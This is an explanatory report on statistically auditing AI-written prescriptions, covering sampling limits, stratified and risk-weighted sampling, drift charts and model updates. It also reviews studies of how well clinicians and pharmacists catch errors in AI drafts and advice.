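The 95% limit is an upper bound on the number of violations, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022), a statistics paper, warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. A manager who hired enough staff to investigate that many violations would probably hire too many people. The paper recommends combining the sample with what people already know, for example from the same software at another hospital. This makes better use of the evidence, but a company auditing itself could choose optimistic starting assumptions,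 so the limit from the sample alone is safer for a public claim.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that staff chose the prescriptions at random, errors are independent, reviewers catch every violation in the sample, and the system doesn't change.

Random selection matters most. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the group's 20,000 prescriptions and find that all 2,000 comply with policy. Those reviews alone prove nothing about the other 18,000, any number of which could violate it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates what the reviewed cases establish by themselves from the guarantee that random selection adds. If physicians pick the cases that are quickest to read, the group loses that guarantee.

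Staff also need to draw the sample from a complete list, not from a log with missing entries like the vendor's. The formula applies only to random samples, so the wording of a contract matters too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic calls the later monthly checks a "structured sampling approach", whereas the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes them as random sampling.

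If staff pick individual prescriptions at random from a month's list, the sample can support a claim about that month even when all the violations have the same cause. Whether errors are independent becomes important when staff review whole batches, such as one clinic's prescriptions for a day, or use one month's results to predict the next month's.

The result is weaker if reviewers miss violations. If they catch 60% of violations, the upper limit on the violation rate after 250 clean reviews rises from 1.19% to about 2%, and showing that the rate is under 1 in 10,000 requires nearly 50,000 clean reviews.

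The group can measure the detection rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases, but this measurement is also uncertain. When reviewers catch all n seeded errors, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives the lower limit on the detection rate as 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. Catching 20 out of 20 therefore shows only that the true rate is at least 86%.

A hospital that reports a separate limit for each of many rules is also more likely to get at least one wrong. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so a report on 20 rules may well contain one that is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends dividing the 5% among the limits. With 20 rules, each limit gets 0.25%, and the number of clean reviews needed to rule out a 1% violation rate rises from 299 to 597 per rule.

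### One month at the hospital group

The group has 20 violations among its 20,000 prescriptions. If it reviews a random 10%, or 2,000, the sample will contain two violations on average. Each violation has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 20 is about 0.9^20, or 12%.

If reviewers catch only 60% of the violations they see, each violation has a 6% chance of being sampled and caught. The chance of catching none rises to 0.94^20, or 29%.

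Even with perfect reviewers, a clean 10% sample is consistent with up to 28 violations that month, because the chance of missing all of them is just above 5% for 28 violations (0.9^28) and just below 5% for 29 (0.9^29). If reviewers catch only 60% of the violations in the sample, a clean result is consistent with up to 48. If perfect reviewers found one violation in the sample, the best estimate for the month would be 10, and the number could be as high as 45.

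A clean month is therefore weak evidence that the group has no violations. If the group had 20 violations every month and reviewers caught every one that was sampled, the chance of at least one clean sample during the year would still be 79%. An honest report of a clean month would also include the results from the other eleven months.

The clean sample does favour lower numbers of violations. It is about 2.9 times as likely if there were 10 violations that month as if there were 20. Kaur recommends reporting this kind of ratio because it shows how much a result should change someone's mind.

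To say at 95% confidence that there were no violations, the group would have to review 19,000 of the 20,000 prescriptions. If there were one violation, a smaller sample would miss it more than 5% of the time. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 violated policy that month would take 15,528 reviews that found no violations. The table's figure of 29,956 is higher because it also covers prescriptions the system has yet to write.

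The number of prescriptions reviewed matters more than the percentage. A company that issues 300 prescriptions a month and reviews 10% of them reads 30. If all 30 are clean, the month's prescriptions could still include 27 violations, or 9% of the total. A regulator that sets only a percentage therefore learns very little from small pilots, when the system is new.

A growing company that keeps its number of reviews fixed risks catching a smaller share of errors. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* gives a worked example in which reviewers can read 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the errors in the cases they read. At 300 cases a day, they read everything. When volume grows to 1,644 cases a day, they read about a third, and the share of all errors they catch falls from 85% to 31%.

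### What 95% agreement leaves open

Agreement rates measured on small samples have the same problem. If a physician agrees with the AI system in 95 of 100 randomly chosen cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 89% to 98%. A system that physicians would disagree with one time in ten could therefore pass a 95% threshold by luck.

More cases narrow this range. A company with four disagreements in 250 cases would report 98.4% agreement, which meets Legion Health's first threshold, but the true rate could still be about 96%.

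Even a precise agreement rate is a poor measure of rare, serious errors. Physicians might disagree with two systems equally often over minor matters, such as whether to renew for 30 or 90 days, while one of the systems also gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 cases. Even if physicians catch every dangerous dose, that system's agreement rate will be only 0.1 percentage points lower. A sample of 100 of its cases has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous dose.

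Audits would be more useful if they reported disagreements by seriousness and gave a separate upper limit for the rate of the most serious kind. Finding no dangerous doses in 100 cases is consistent with a rate of up to 3%. A hospital that would not accept a 3% rate could then see that 100 cases were too few.

The reviewers' standard can matter more than the sample size. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of software that writes clinical notes, flagged between 28% and 97% of notes for errors, depending only on how strict the review was.

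### Reviewing riskier prescriptions more often

Auditors can find more violations with the same number of reviews if they know which prescriptions are more likely to contain them. In stratified sampling, they divide the prescriptions into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. In risk-weighted sampling, they also review a larger share of the prescriptions they consider more dangerous or more likely to be wrong.

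Suppose 2,000 of the group's prescriptions are for blood thinners or drugs whose dose depends on kidney function, and these include 15 of the 20 violations. The other 18,000 contain the remaining five. Staff review 1,000 prescriptions from each stratum instead of 2,000 drawn at random from all 20,000.

| Stratum | Prescriptions | Reviewed | True violations | Average number in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
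| High-risk drugs | 2,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Other drugs | 18,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 7.8 |

The simple random sample contains two violations on average, and this one contains nearly eight. The chance of drawing no violations falls from 12% to less than 1 in 40,000.

However, the raw violation rate in this sample is misleading. If reviewers find eight violations, all among the high-risk drugs, the raw rate is eight in 2,000, or 0.4%. This is five times the estimated rate for all prescriptions, 0.08%, because half of the sample came from a stratum that makes up only a tenth of the prescriptions.

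To estimate the overall rate, staff count each violation as one divided by the chance that its prescription would be sampled. High-risk prescriptions had a 1 in 2 chance, so a violation in one counts as 2. The others had a 1 in 18 chance, so a violation in one of those would count as 18. All eight violations were in high-risk prescriptions, so the estimate for the month is 16 violations, or 0.08% of prescriptions.

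This estimate is right on average, but it is unstable when reviewers check very few low-risk prescriptions. If they had also found one violation among the other drugs, the estimate would have risen from 16 to 34.

Risk-weighted sampling also weakens any claim that the month had no violations. If the risk-weighted sample had contained none, there could still have been up to 52 among the 18,000 other prescriptions, compared with up to 28 in the whole month if a simple random sample had contained none. A hospital that wants to find violations and also make a claim about all its prescriptions might use half its reviews for a simple random sample and the rest for the high-risk drugs.

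*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested combining strata with risk weights on six datasets. The dataset closest to the hospital group's problem came from a working commercial system that made errors in 0.44% of 342,035 cases. With 500 reviews, stratified sampling was 2.6 times as efficient as simple random sampling, risk-weighted sampling 4.2 times, and the combination 6.3 times. The paper measured efficiency by the average squared error of the estimate, so 500 reviews chosen by the combined method gave about the same accuracy as roughly 3,200 chosen at random.

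On a small set of breast cancer cases, risk weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the risk scores predicted the errors poorly. Adding strata corrected this. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro assumed that a reviewer always gives the right answer, so the gains they report don't extend to violations that reviewers overlook.

The reweighted estimate is unbiased even if the risk score is inaccurate, because the correction depends only on each prescription's chance of selection, which staff know. But every prescription must have some chance of being selected. If the group never reviews melatonin because it seems harmless, staff can't estimate from the sample how many melatonin renewals break a rule.

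The same caution applies to any test that uses only difficult cases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that 67% of an automated scorer's flags were correct on a set of 81 hard cases, compared with 23 of 24 (96%) in a representative sample. A vendor and a critic could therefore accurately quote very different figures for the same scorer.

### When one fault causes many violations

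AI systems and the software around them can make the same mistake many times. If a database update removes the kidney warning for one brand of tablet, every patient who takes it may get a prescription that violates policy. Repeated mistakes are in some ways easier to deal with than scattered ones. If all 20 of the group's violations came from that update, a 10% random sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one, and staff could then search the records for every other prescription of that brand. If the 20 had nothing in common, finding two would do little to help staff find the other 18.

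Repeated errors cause more trouble when reviewers take prescriptions in batches. Prescriptions from the same clinic on the same day tend to be alike, so reading 25 of them provides less information than reading 25 from all over the group. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the batch size, and ρ measures how alike errors are within a batch, from 0 (no more alike than errors in different batches) to 1 (identical). With batches of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 2,000 reviews then give only as much information as about 588 independent ones, and the limit after a sample with no errors rises from 0.15% to about 0.5%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and, for a formal result, recommends a statistical model that represents the batches directly.

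Auditors can also count the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Kaur points out that the testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and that the published count does not show how many of those were harmful. In a prescription audit, "four in 328 patients" and "four in 1,640 prescriptions" would be different findings, so auditors need to state whether they counted patients or prescriptions.

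### Control charts for drift

Drift is a gradual change in how a system performs. It can happen because the software changes or because the mix of patients does, for example when a new clinic sends older people with more kidney disease.

A control chart plots a measure such as the weekly violation rate and raises an alarm when the measure leaves its normal range. Control charts work poorly for rare violations. If the group's violations doubled from 20 to 40 a month, its 10% sample would contain four on average instead of two. But even without a change, the sample would contain four or more in about 13% of months.

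More common events, such as reviewers disagreeing with the AI system, are easier to chart. Suppose reviewers normally disagree in 5% of cases, or 25 of the 500 they review each week. An ordinary control chart might trigger an alarm at 40 disagreements, about three standard deviations above normal. It would catch a sudden failure but could miss a slow rise in disagreements for months.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is designed to detect slow changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes how it adds up small departures from the expected value until the total crosses a threshold. In the example below, the normal count is 25 disagreements, and staff allow two more. They add any excess over 27 to a running total, subtract any shortfall without letting the total go below zero, and investigate when the total passes 12.

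| Week | Disagreements in 500 reviews | Difference from 27 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 31 | 4 | 14 |

No single week comes near 40, but the CUSUM chart signals a change in week five. With these settings, it would also give a false alarm about once a year if nothing had changed. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection of real changes.

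*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes charting how often clinicians disagree with an AI reviewer on random audits. It notes that a rise could come from the AI reviewer, the clinical system or the mix of patients, so an alarm alone doesn't identify the cause. Staff should investigate all three before switching anything off, because an AI reviewer that blocks unsafe outputs may still be protecting patients even if it performs worse than before.

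Hospitals can detect some changes in their patients without reviewing any prescriptions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends testing separately for changes in the patients and changes in the model's performance. Testing performance requires correct answers to compare with the model's, and these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Staff can test for changes in patients' ages or kidney results using only the records. The results can show that earlier audits covered a different population, but not whether the system has made more mistakes.

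### How a model update weakens earlier evidence

A sample of prescriptions is evidence about the system that wrote them. If the vendor replaces the model, changes its instructions or connects it to a new drug database, the group no longer knows whether the old violation rate applies.

At 2,000 reviews a month, the group would need 15 months without finding a violation to show that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the vendor updates the model every three months, no version gets more than 6,000 reviews, enough to show at best a rate below about 1 in 2,000. Combining reviews from different versions would give a larger sample, but this assumes that the updates made no difference, which is part of what the audit is supposed to check.

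Doctronic's system is expected to change under the company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which mentions regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters and the use of clinical outcomes to train the AI. But the agreement's review phases depend on the number of patients since the programme began, and they do not restart after an update. A new version could therefore receive the lighter checks introduced for an earlier one, even if no physician had reviewed the new version before issue.

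Restarting full review after every small correction would be expensive, and it might discourage the company from fixing faults. A cheaper approach is to run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have physicians review only the cases where the outputs differ. If the versions differ on 300 of 20,000 cases, physicians can read all 300 in about 15 hours, at three minutes each. Some differences will be due to chance, so staff should run each version more than once.

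This comparison shows what changed, but it won't reveal errors that both versions make. Stored cases also can't show how patients will answer if the new version asks different questions. The group should therefore also review a fresh random sample after the update and report the results for each version separately.

### How billing auditors choose samples

Auditors in American healthcare have long used samples, mostly to check whether hospitals and doctors have overcharged public insurance programmes. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Health and Human Services sets many of the rules. When it settles a case with a provider, it may require a corporate integrity agreement, under which an outside organisation usually reviews the provider's claims.

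According to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, some older agreements start with a random "discovery sample" of 50 paid claims. If the net financial error rate is 5% or more, the reviewers must draw a larger sample and trace how the errors happened. An older version, *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ*, required the larger sample to estimate the overpayment to within 25% at 90% confidence. Newer agreements require a sample of 100 claims and have no error threshold. The provider repays any overpayments found and works out whether the law requires further sampling or a larger repayment.

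When providers report themselves under the 2013 self-disclosure rules, any sample they use must include at least 100 claims, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OIG Issues Revised Self Disclosure Protocol* (2013). Charles River Associates' *Provider Self Disclosure Protocol* warns that 100 may be too few for statistically defensible results.

Such samples are much too small to detect rare prescribing violations reliably. At the hospital group's rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 100 would contain no violations about 90% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 95% of the time. Small samples make more sense in billing, where the auditor often already suspects a problem and mainly wants to know how much money the provider owes.

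The 5% threshold also applies to the net amount overpaid, not the number of mistakes. Suppose 50 claims total $10,000. Three are overpaid by $150 each and one is underpaid by $100. The net overpayment is $350, or 3.5%, so the provider stays below the threshold even though 8% of the claims are wrong. PYA (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, calls the first percentage the financial error rate and the second the claims error rate. Prescription auditors should use the equivalent of the claims error rate, because one patient's overdose doesn't cancel out another's missed dose.

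Several billing rules would work well for prescriptions. If a provider can't find the records for a claim in the sample, HHS OIG treats the whole payment as an error and doesn't let the provider substitute another claim. The same approach would stop the hospital group's staff from replacing prescriptions that have incomplete logs with ones that are easier to check. Counting missing records as violations could overstate the violation rate, so a prescription audit should count them against the group but also report them separately.

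The Defense Health Agency (2024), which runs the US military's health plan, requires its contractors to record the seed of each random sample. The seed is the number the software starts from when it generates the sample, so another auditor can use it to recreate the sample and confirm that nobody replaced an inconvenient case. Recording the seed takes almost no effort, and a vendor that reviews its own prescriptions could do the same.

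When billing auditors extrapolate from a sample, the provider repays the best estimate of the overpayment, not the highest amount consistent with the data. This is a reasonable way to settle a debt because errors in either direction should roughly even out over many audits. If staff find no errors in a sample of prescriptions, the best estimate of the error rate is zero whether they reviewed 50 or 5,000, so the audit report should also give the highest error rate consistent with the data.

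## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Reviewing more prescriptions helps only if reviewers can recognise violations. Researchers measure this by giving clinicians computer advice or drafts with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. In three experiments on medication errors, people working without computer help caught about half of the errors. With help, they caught between 22% and 98%, depending mostly on whether the computer was right.

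### Physicians shown wrong drafts and diagnoses

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians could edit every draft before "sending" it, but on average they missed two thirds of the faulty ones. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy.

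This study tested review before sending. It had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies, so it can't show whether the drafts increased mistakes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all the drafts they used. This is only slightly reassuring, because a physician can change a draft's wording and still miss an incorrect dose.

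Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the three faulty cases account for the whole difference, wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

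The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover. With 22 physicians in each group, a few missing people could change the averages somewhat. The trial measured the quality of decisions made with AI advice, which differs from a detection rate because a physician can reject the AI's diagnosis and still choose another wrong one.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where a physician started with the right answer and the AI system had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times (65%).

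Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more inclined to see support. Still, a hospital should not assume that adding a guideline link to each drafted prescription will make errors easier to catch.

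### Prescribers and pharmacists checking drug orders

The experiment closest to prescribing used ordinary software warnings. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 Australian medical students prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The students missed the error in 49% of scenarios without warnings and in 8% with correct warnings.

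In other scenarios the software gave no warning about the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one instead. The students then missed 78% of the errors, many more than when they had no software. They also left out the safe drug 64% of the time. The researchers had told them that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

Pharmacists have taken part in three similar experiments. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to check whether photographs of filled bottles showed the right pills. Without AI help, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong fills. When the AI wrongly approved a fill, pharmacists who saw only its yes-or-no findings rejected 76.7%, and those who also saw its confidence level rejected 83.3%. Each group had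 15 pharmacists who each saw only two such bottles, so these rates represent 23 and 25 rejections out of 30. The difference is too small to show that displaying confidence helps. The task also tests eyesight more than clinical judgement.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave six pharmacists the charts of invented hospital patients. The charts typically had 13 drug orders each and contained 91 error scenarios in total. The pharmacists identified 46% of the problems on their own and 61% with a language model's help, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse on dosing errors with the model (43%) than without it (52%). In earlier testing, the model had found only about half of the errors, and Ong and colleagues suggest that its dosing information may have been out of date.

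In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu and colleagues had two junior pharmacists retrospectively review 213 real prescriptions, with and without a language model's alerts. Senior pharmacists had separately judged 62 of the prescriptions to be inappropriate. The junior pharmacists caught 34 of these (55%) without the model and 61 (98%) with it.

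This is a striking improvement, but the model had flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions by itself. The study therefore didn't test whether the pharmacists would catch an inappropriate prescription that the model had missed. The model also raised 15 false flags, and the pharmacists accepted five of them.

| Study | Share of cases with an error | Errors caught without help | Errors caught with help | When the review took place |
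|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | Not tested | 33% | Before sending |
| Lyell and colleagues | Every scenario | 51% | 92% with correct warnings, 22% with wrong ones | While prescribing |
| Lester and colleagues | 24 of 100 bottles | 81% | 92–96% when the AI was right, 77–83% when it was wrong | Before dispensing |
| Ong and colleagues | 91 errors in 40 charts | 46% | 61% | Simulated review of hospital orders |
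| Liu and colleagues | 62 of 213 prescriptions | 55% | 98% | After issue |

Only Liu and colleagues measured retrospective review, which most prescription audits rely on. None of the five studies examined prescriptions written by an AI system. There is little evidence elsewhere in pharmacy either. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* examined 1,733 papers on AI in pharmacy practice. Of these, 265 discussed risks to patients, and they described possible harms rather than actual ones.

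### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept wrong advice, as when Lyell's students dropped a safe drug because the software had warned about it, or to overlook a problem because the software gave no warning. An AI system that drafts prescriptions can cause both mistakes at once, because a finished order is a recommendation to prescribe, and the lack of any warning suggests that the system found nothing wrong.

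Wrong AI ratings can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. When later ratings were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

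Wrong automated advice has also led to unnecessary prescriptions. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

Published rates of automation bias can differ widely because researchers divide by different totals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts changed a right assessment to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In Chanda's experiment, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer 35% of the time. An auditor needs this last kind of rate because it describes what happens when the AI makes a mistake.

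Explanations don't reliably help clinicians catch AI errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI to write clinical documents said they checked about 70% of its outputs line by line, and those who trusted it more reported checking less. These figures are self-reported, so the true rate of checking may be lower.

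Cues about when to distrust the AI look more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among possible remedies. In a second trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), some of the 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone. However, half of the recommendations were wrong, so a good rating system would have flagged errors often. Nearly every light would be green for a hospital's ordinary prescriptions, and physicians might stop checking the ratings.

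Lyell's experiment is direct evidence of automation bias in prescribing with software warnings. Physicians probably respond the same way to prescriptions drafted by a language model, but this is an inference from how consistently the effect appears in other tasks.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A person who has found nothing in the last hundred pictures tends to give up sooner on the next one.

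Detection rates at the hypothetical hospital group are probably lower than in the five experiments in the table. At least a fifth of the cases in each experiment contained an error, while only one in 1,000 of the group's prescriptions violates policy. The group's AI system would also be right far more often than the systems in these studies, which gives reviewers more reason to trust it. The pill-recognition AI that Lester and colleagues used is normally 98.46% accurate, but they chose cases on which it was right only 79% of the time so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes.

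None of these studies tested prescription review at a realistic error rate, because doing so would take too much reviewer time. To show one reviewer 30 violations at a rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers would need 30,000 prescriptions, which would take that person 1,500 hours at three minutes each. The effect may be smaller for prescriptions than for pictures, because a pharmacist who opens the laboratory results and reads the date every time is less able to stop early than someone scanning a page for anything odd.

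Alerts are also less useful when errors are rare. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 80% of their model's flags were correct when 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate, but that only 35% would be correct if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate. With the same accuracy on the hospital group's 20,000 prescriptions, the model would flag the 20 violations along with nearly 2,000 compliant prescriptions. About 99 of every 100 flags would be false, and a pharmacist used to dismissing them may well dismiss a correct one.

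### Time pressure

The experiments only partly support the idea that hurried reviewers miss more errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts gave up a right assessment for the AI's wrong one about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure. But their estimates were further from the truth when they were under time pressure.

Lyell and colleagues interrupted students in the middle of prescribing and made them calculate a dose before continuing. Neither the interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases significantly affected the errors they missed. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, pharmacists did no worse on patients with more complex medication.

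*Performance of large language models in prescription review* states that heavy daily workloads in routine prescription review inevitably lead to inconsistent checking. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. With the model's alerts, the pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' study caught more errors and worked faster, taking 1.12 minutes per prescription instead of 2.33. They saved time because the software had already looked up the drug information. None of these experiments required someone to approve prescriptions for eight hours with a queue building up, so they don't rule out a large effect from a full day's work.

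### Missing information

Reviewers can see a wrong dose on the screen, but a draft that leaves out a fact can look normal. For example, an AI-written renewal for metformin may show the right drug and dose and a tidy summary of the patient's diabetes but omit last week's hospital stay for kidney failure, and nothing in the draft would prompt the reviewer to look for it.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is the main weakness of AI summaries of patients' notes and is harder to detect than invented content. It recommends giving physicians access to the source notes. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a clinician describes a well-written AI discharge summary that listed a patient's new drugs but left out why the hospital had started them. It gave no reason for an unusual combination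 of painkillers or for the dose of a seizure drug, and it didn't mention whether the patient had had a seizure. The next prescriber would need that information to decide whether to continue the seizure drug.

The evidence for prescriptions is less direct. Lyell's students missed far more errors when the software gave no warning, even though they had the relevant facts in front of them. Reviewers would presumably do worse when they have to find those facts elsewhere in the chart. Liu's study can't settle this because neither the model nor its reference data included laboratory results or allergies. The study therefore couldn't measure whether a renewal should have waited for a kidney test.

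### How consistently reviewers judge the same prescription

A detection rate requires a right answer to compare with, and clinicians often disagree about what that is, as the physicians in Utah's pilots did. A simple percentage of agreement exaggerates how consistent they are, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

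κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Working alone, one of the pharmacists in Liu and colleagues' study agreed with the senior panel on 84.1% of prescriptions, with a kappa of 0.55. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" by a common convention. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 64% of the prescriptions.

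Correcting for chance agreement matters even more when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 1,000 prescriptions, but they have only five flags in common. They agree on 990 prescriptions, or 99%. Chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement, so kappa is only 0.49. Reporting only the 99% would hide that each reviewer did not flag half of the prescriptions the other flagged.

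Narrower questions produce more consistent answers. When two senior pharmacists in the same study judged whether the AI's statements contradicted the drug's package insert or established guidance, their kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI summaries for broad qualities such as completeness and readability. Their measured agreement was moderate, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true agreement may have been poor. This is only a rough comparison because the questions and reviewers differ, but it suggests that reviewers would agree more often on "was there a kidney test within 12 months?" than on whether a renewal was appropriate.

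Reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when they know it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess cases in which a patient was injured. Some anaesthetists read that the injury was temporary, and others read an otherwise identical case in which it was permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

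Hindsight bias is a problem for audits that start from complaints. A reviewer who knows that a woman's kidneys failed three weeks after her metformin renewal may see warning signs in the chart that nobody would otherwise have remarked on. To reduce this bias, staff can remove everything recorded after the renewal and mix her case with similar ones in which nothing went wrong. A fixed rule based on the date of a kidney test is less vulnerable, because that date does not depend on what happened later.

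### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who decides on a dose before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and is less likely to start from the AI's figure. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Yin and colleagues in which physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice came after their first judgement. But it also cites an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. Those who judged first rarely changed their minds, even when the AI could have helped them.

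Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prevent automation bias either. Every physician in Chanda's experiment did this, and they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 17 of 48 cases.

Kim and colleagues' own experiment measured pharmacists' trust in the AI, not how often they caught errors. Fifty pharmacists checked filled bottles, and in one condition they saw the AI's advice only when it differed from their decision. When that advice contradicted a correct decision, their trust fell further than when they had seen the advice from the start. Repeated false alerts could therefore lead pharmacists to ignore correct ones, although the experiment didn't test this.

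If physicians have to work out a prescription before reading the AI's version, they lose much of the time that AI saves. This approach suits a retrospective audit better, because no patient is waiting while reviewers decide from the chart whether to renew and at what dose before opening the AI's prescription.

### Two independent reviewers

If each of two reviewers catches 60% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases. In Biro and colleagues' study, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, so two of them picked at random would both have missed a given draft at least 41% of the time.

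Even experts who review prescriptions separately can miss errors. In Liu and colleagues' study, two senior pharmacists set the correct answers, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled their disagreements. When this panel rechecked prescriptions that the junior pharmacists or the model had flagged, it found three inappropriate ones that it had originally passed.

Comparing two reviewers' findings also gives an estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 violations and the second finds 10, with six found by both. The second caught six of the first's 12, which suggests that the second's 10 are about half of all violations, so the total is about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The two found 16 between them, so about four remain. If some violations are hard for everyone to catch, the overlap will be misleadingly large and the estimate too low.

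Using two reviewers works only if the second can't see the first one's decisions. Doing this for every prescription would double the hospital group's review time from 1,000 to 2,000 hours a month. The group could instead use two reviewers for an audit sample and for the most dangerous drugs, and one for the rest.

### Seeded errors

The most direct way for a hospital to measure its own detection rate is to seed errors. Suppose the hospital group adds 40 prescriptions with known violations to the month's review, and reviewers catch 24. Their detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 45% to 74%. If reviewers also found 12 real violations, the true number was probably about 20, rather than the 12 the group would have reported without the seeded errors. Allowing for the uncertainty in the detection rate, the true number was probably between 16 and 27.

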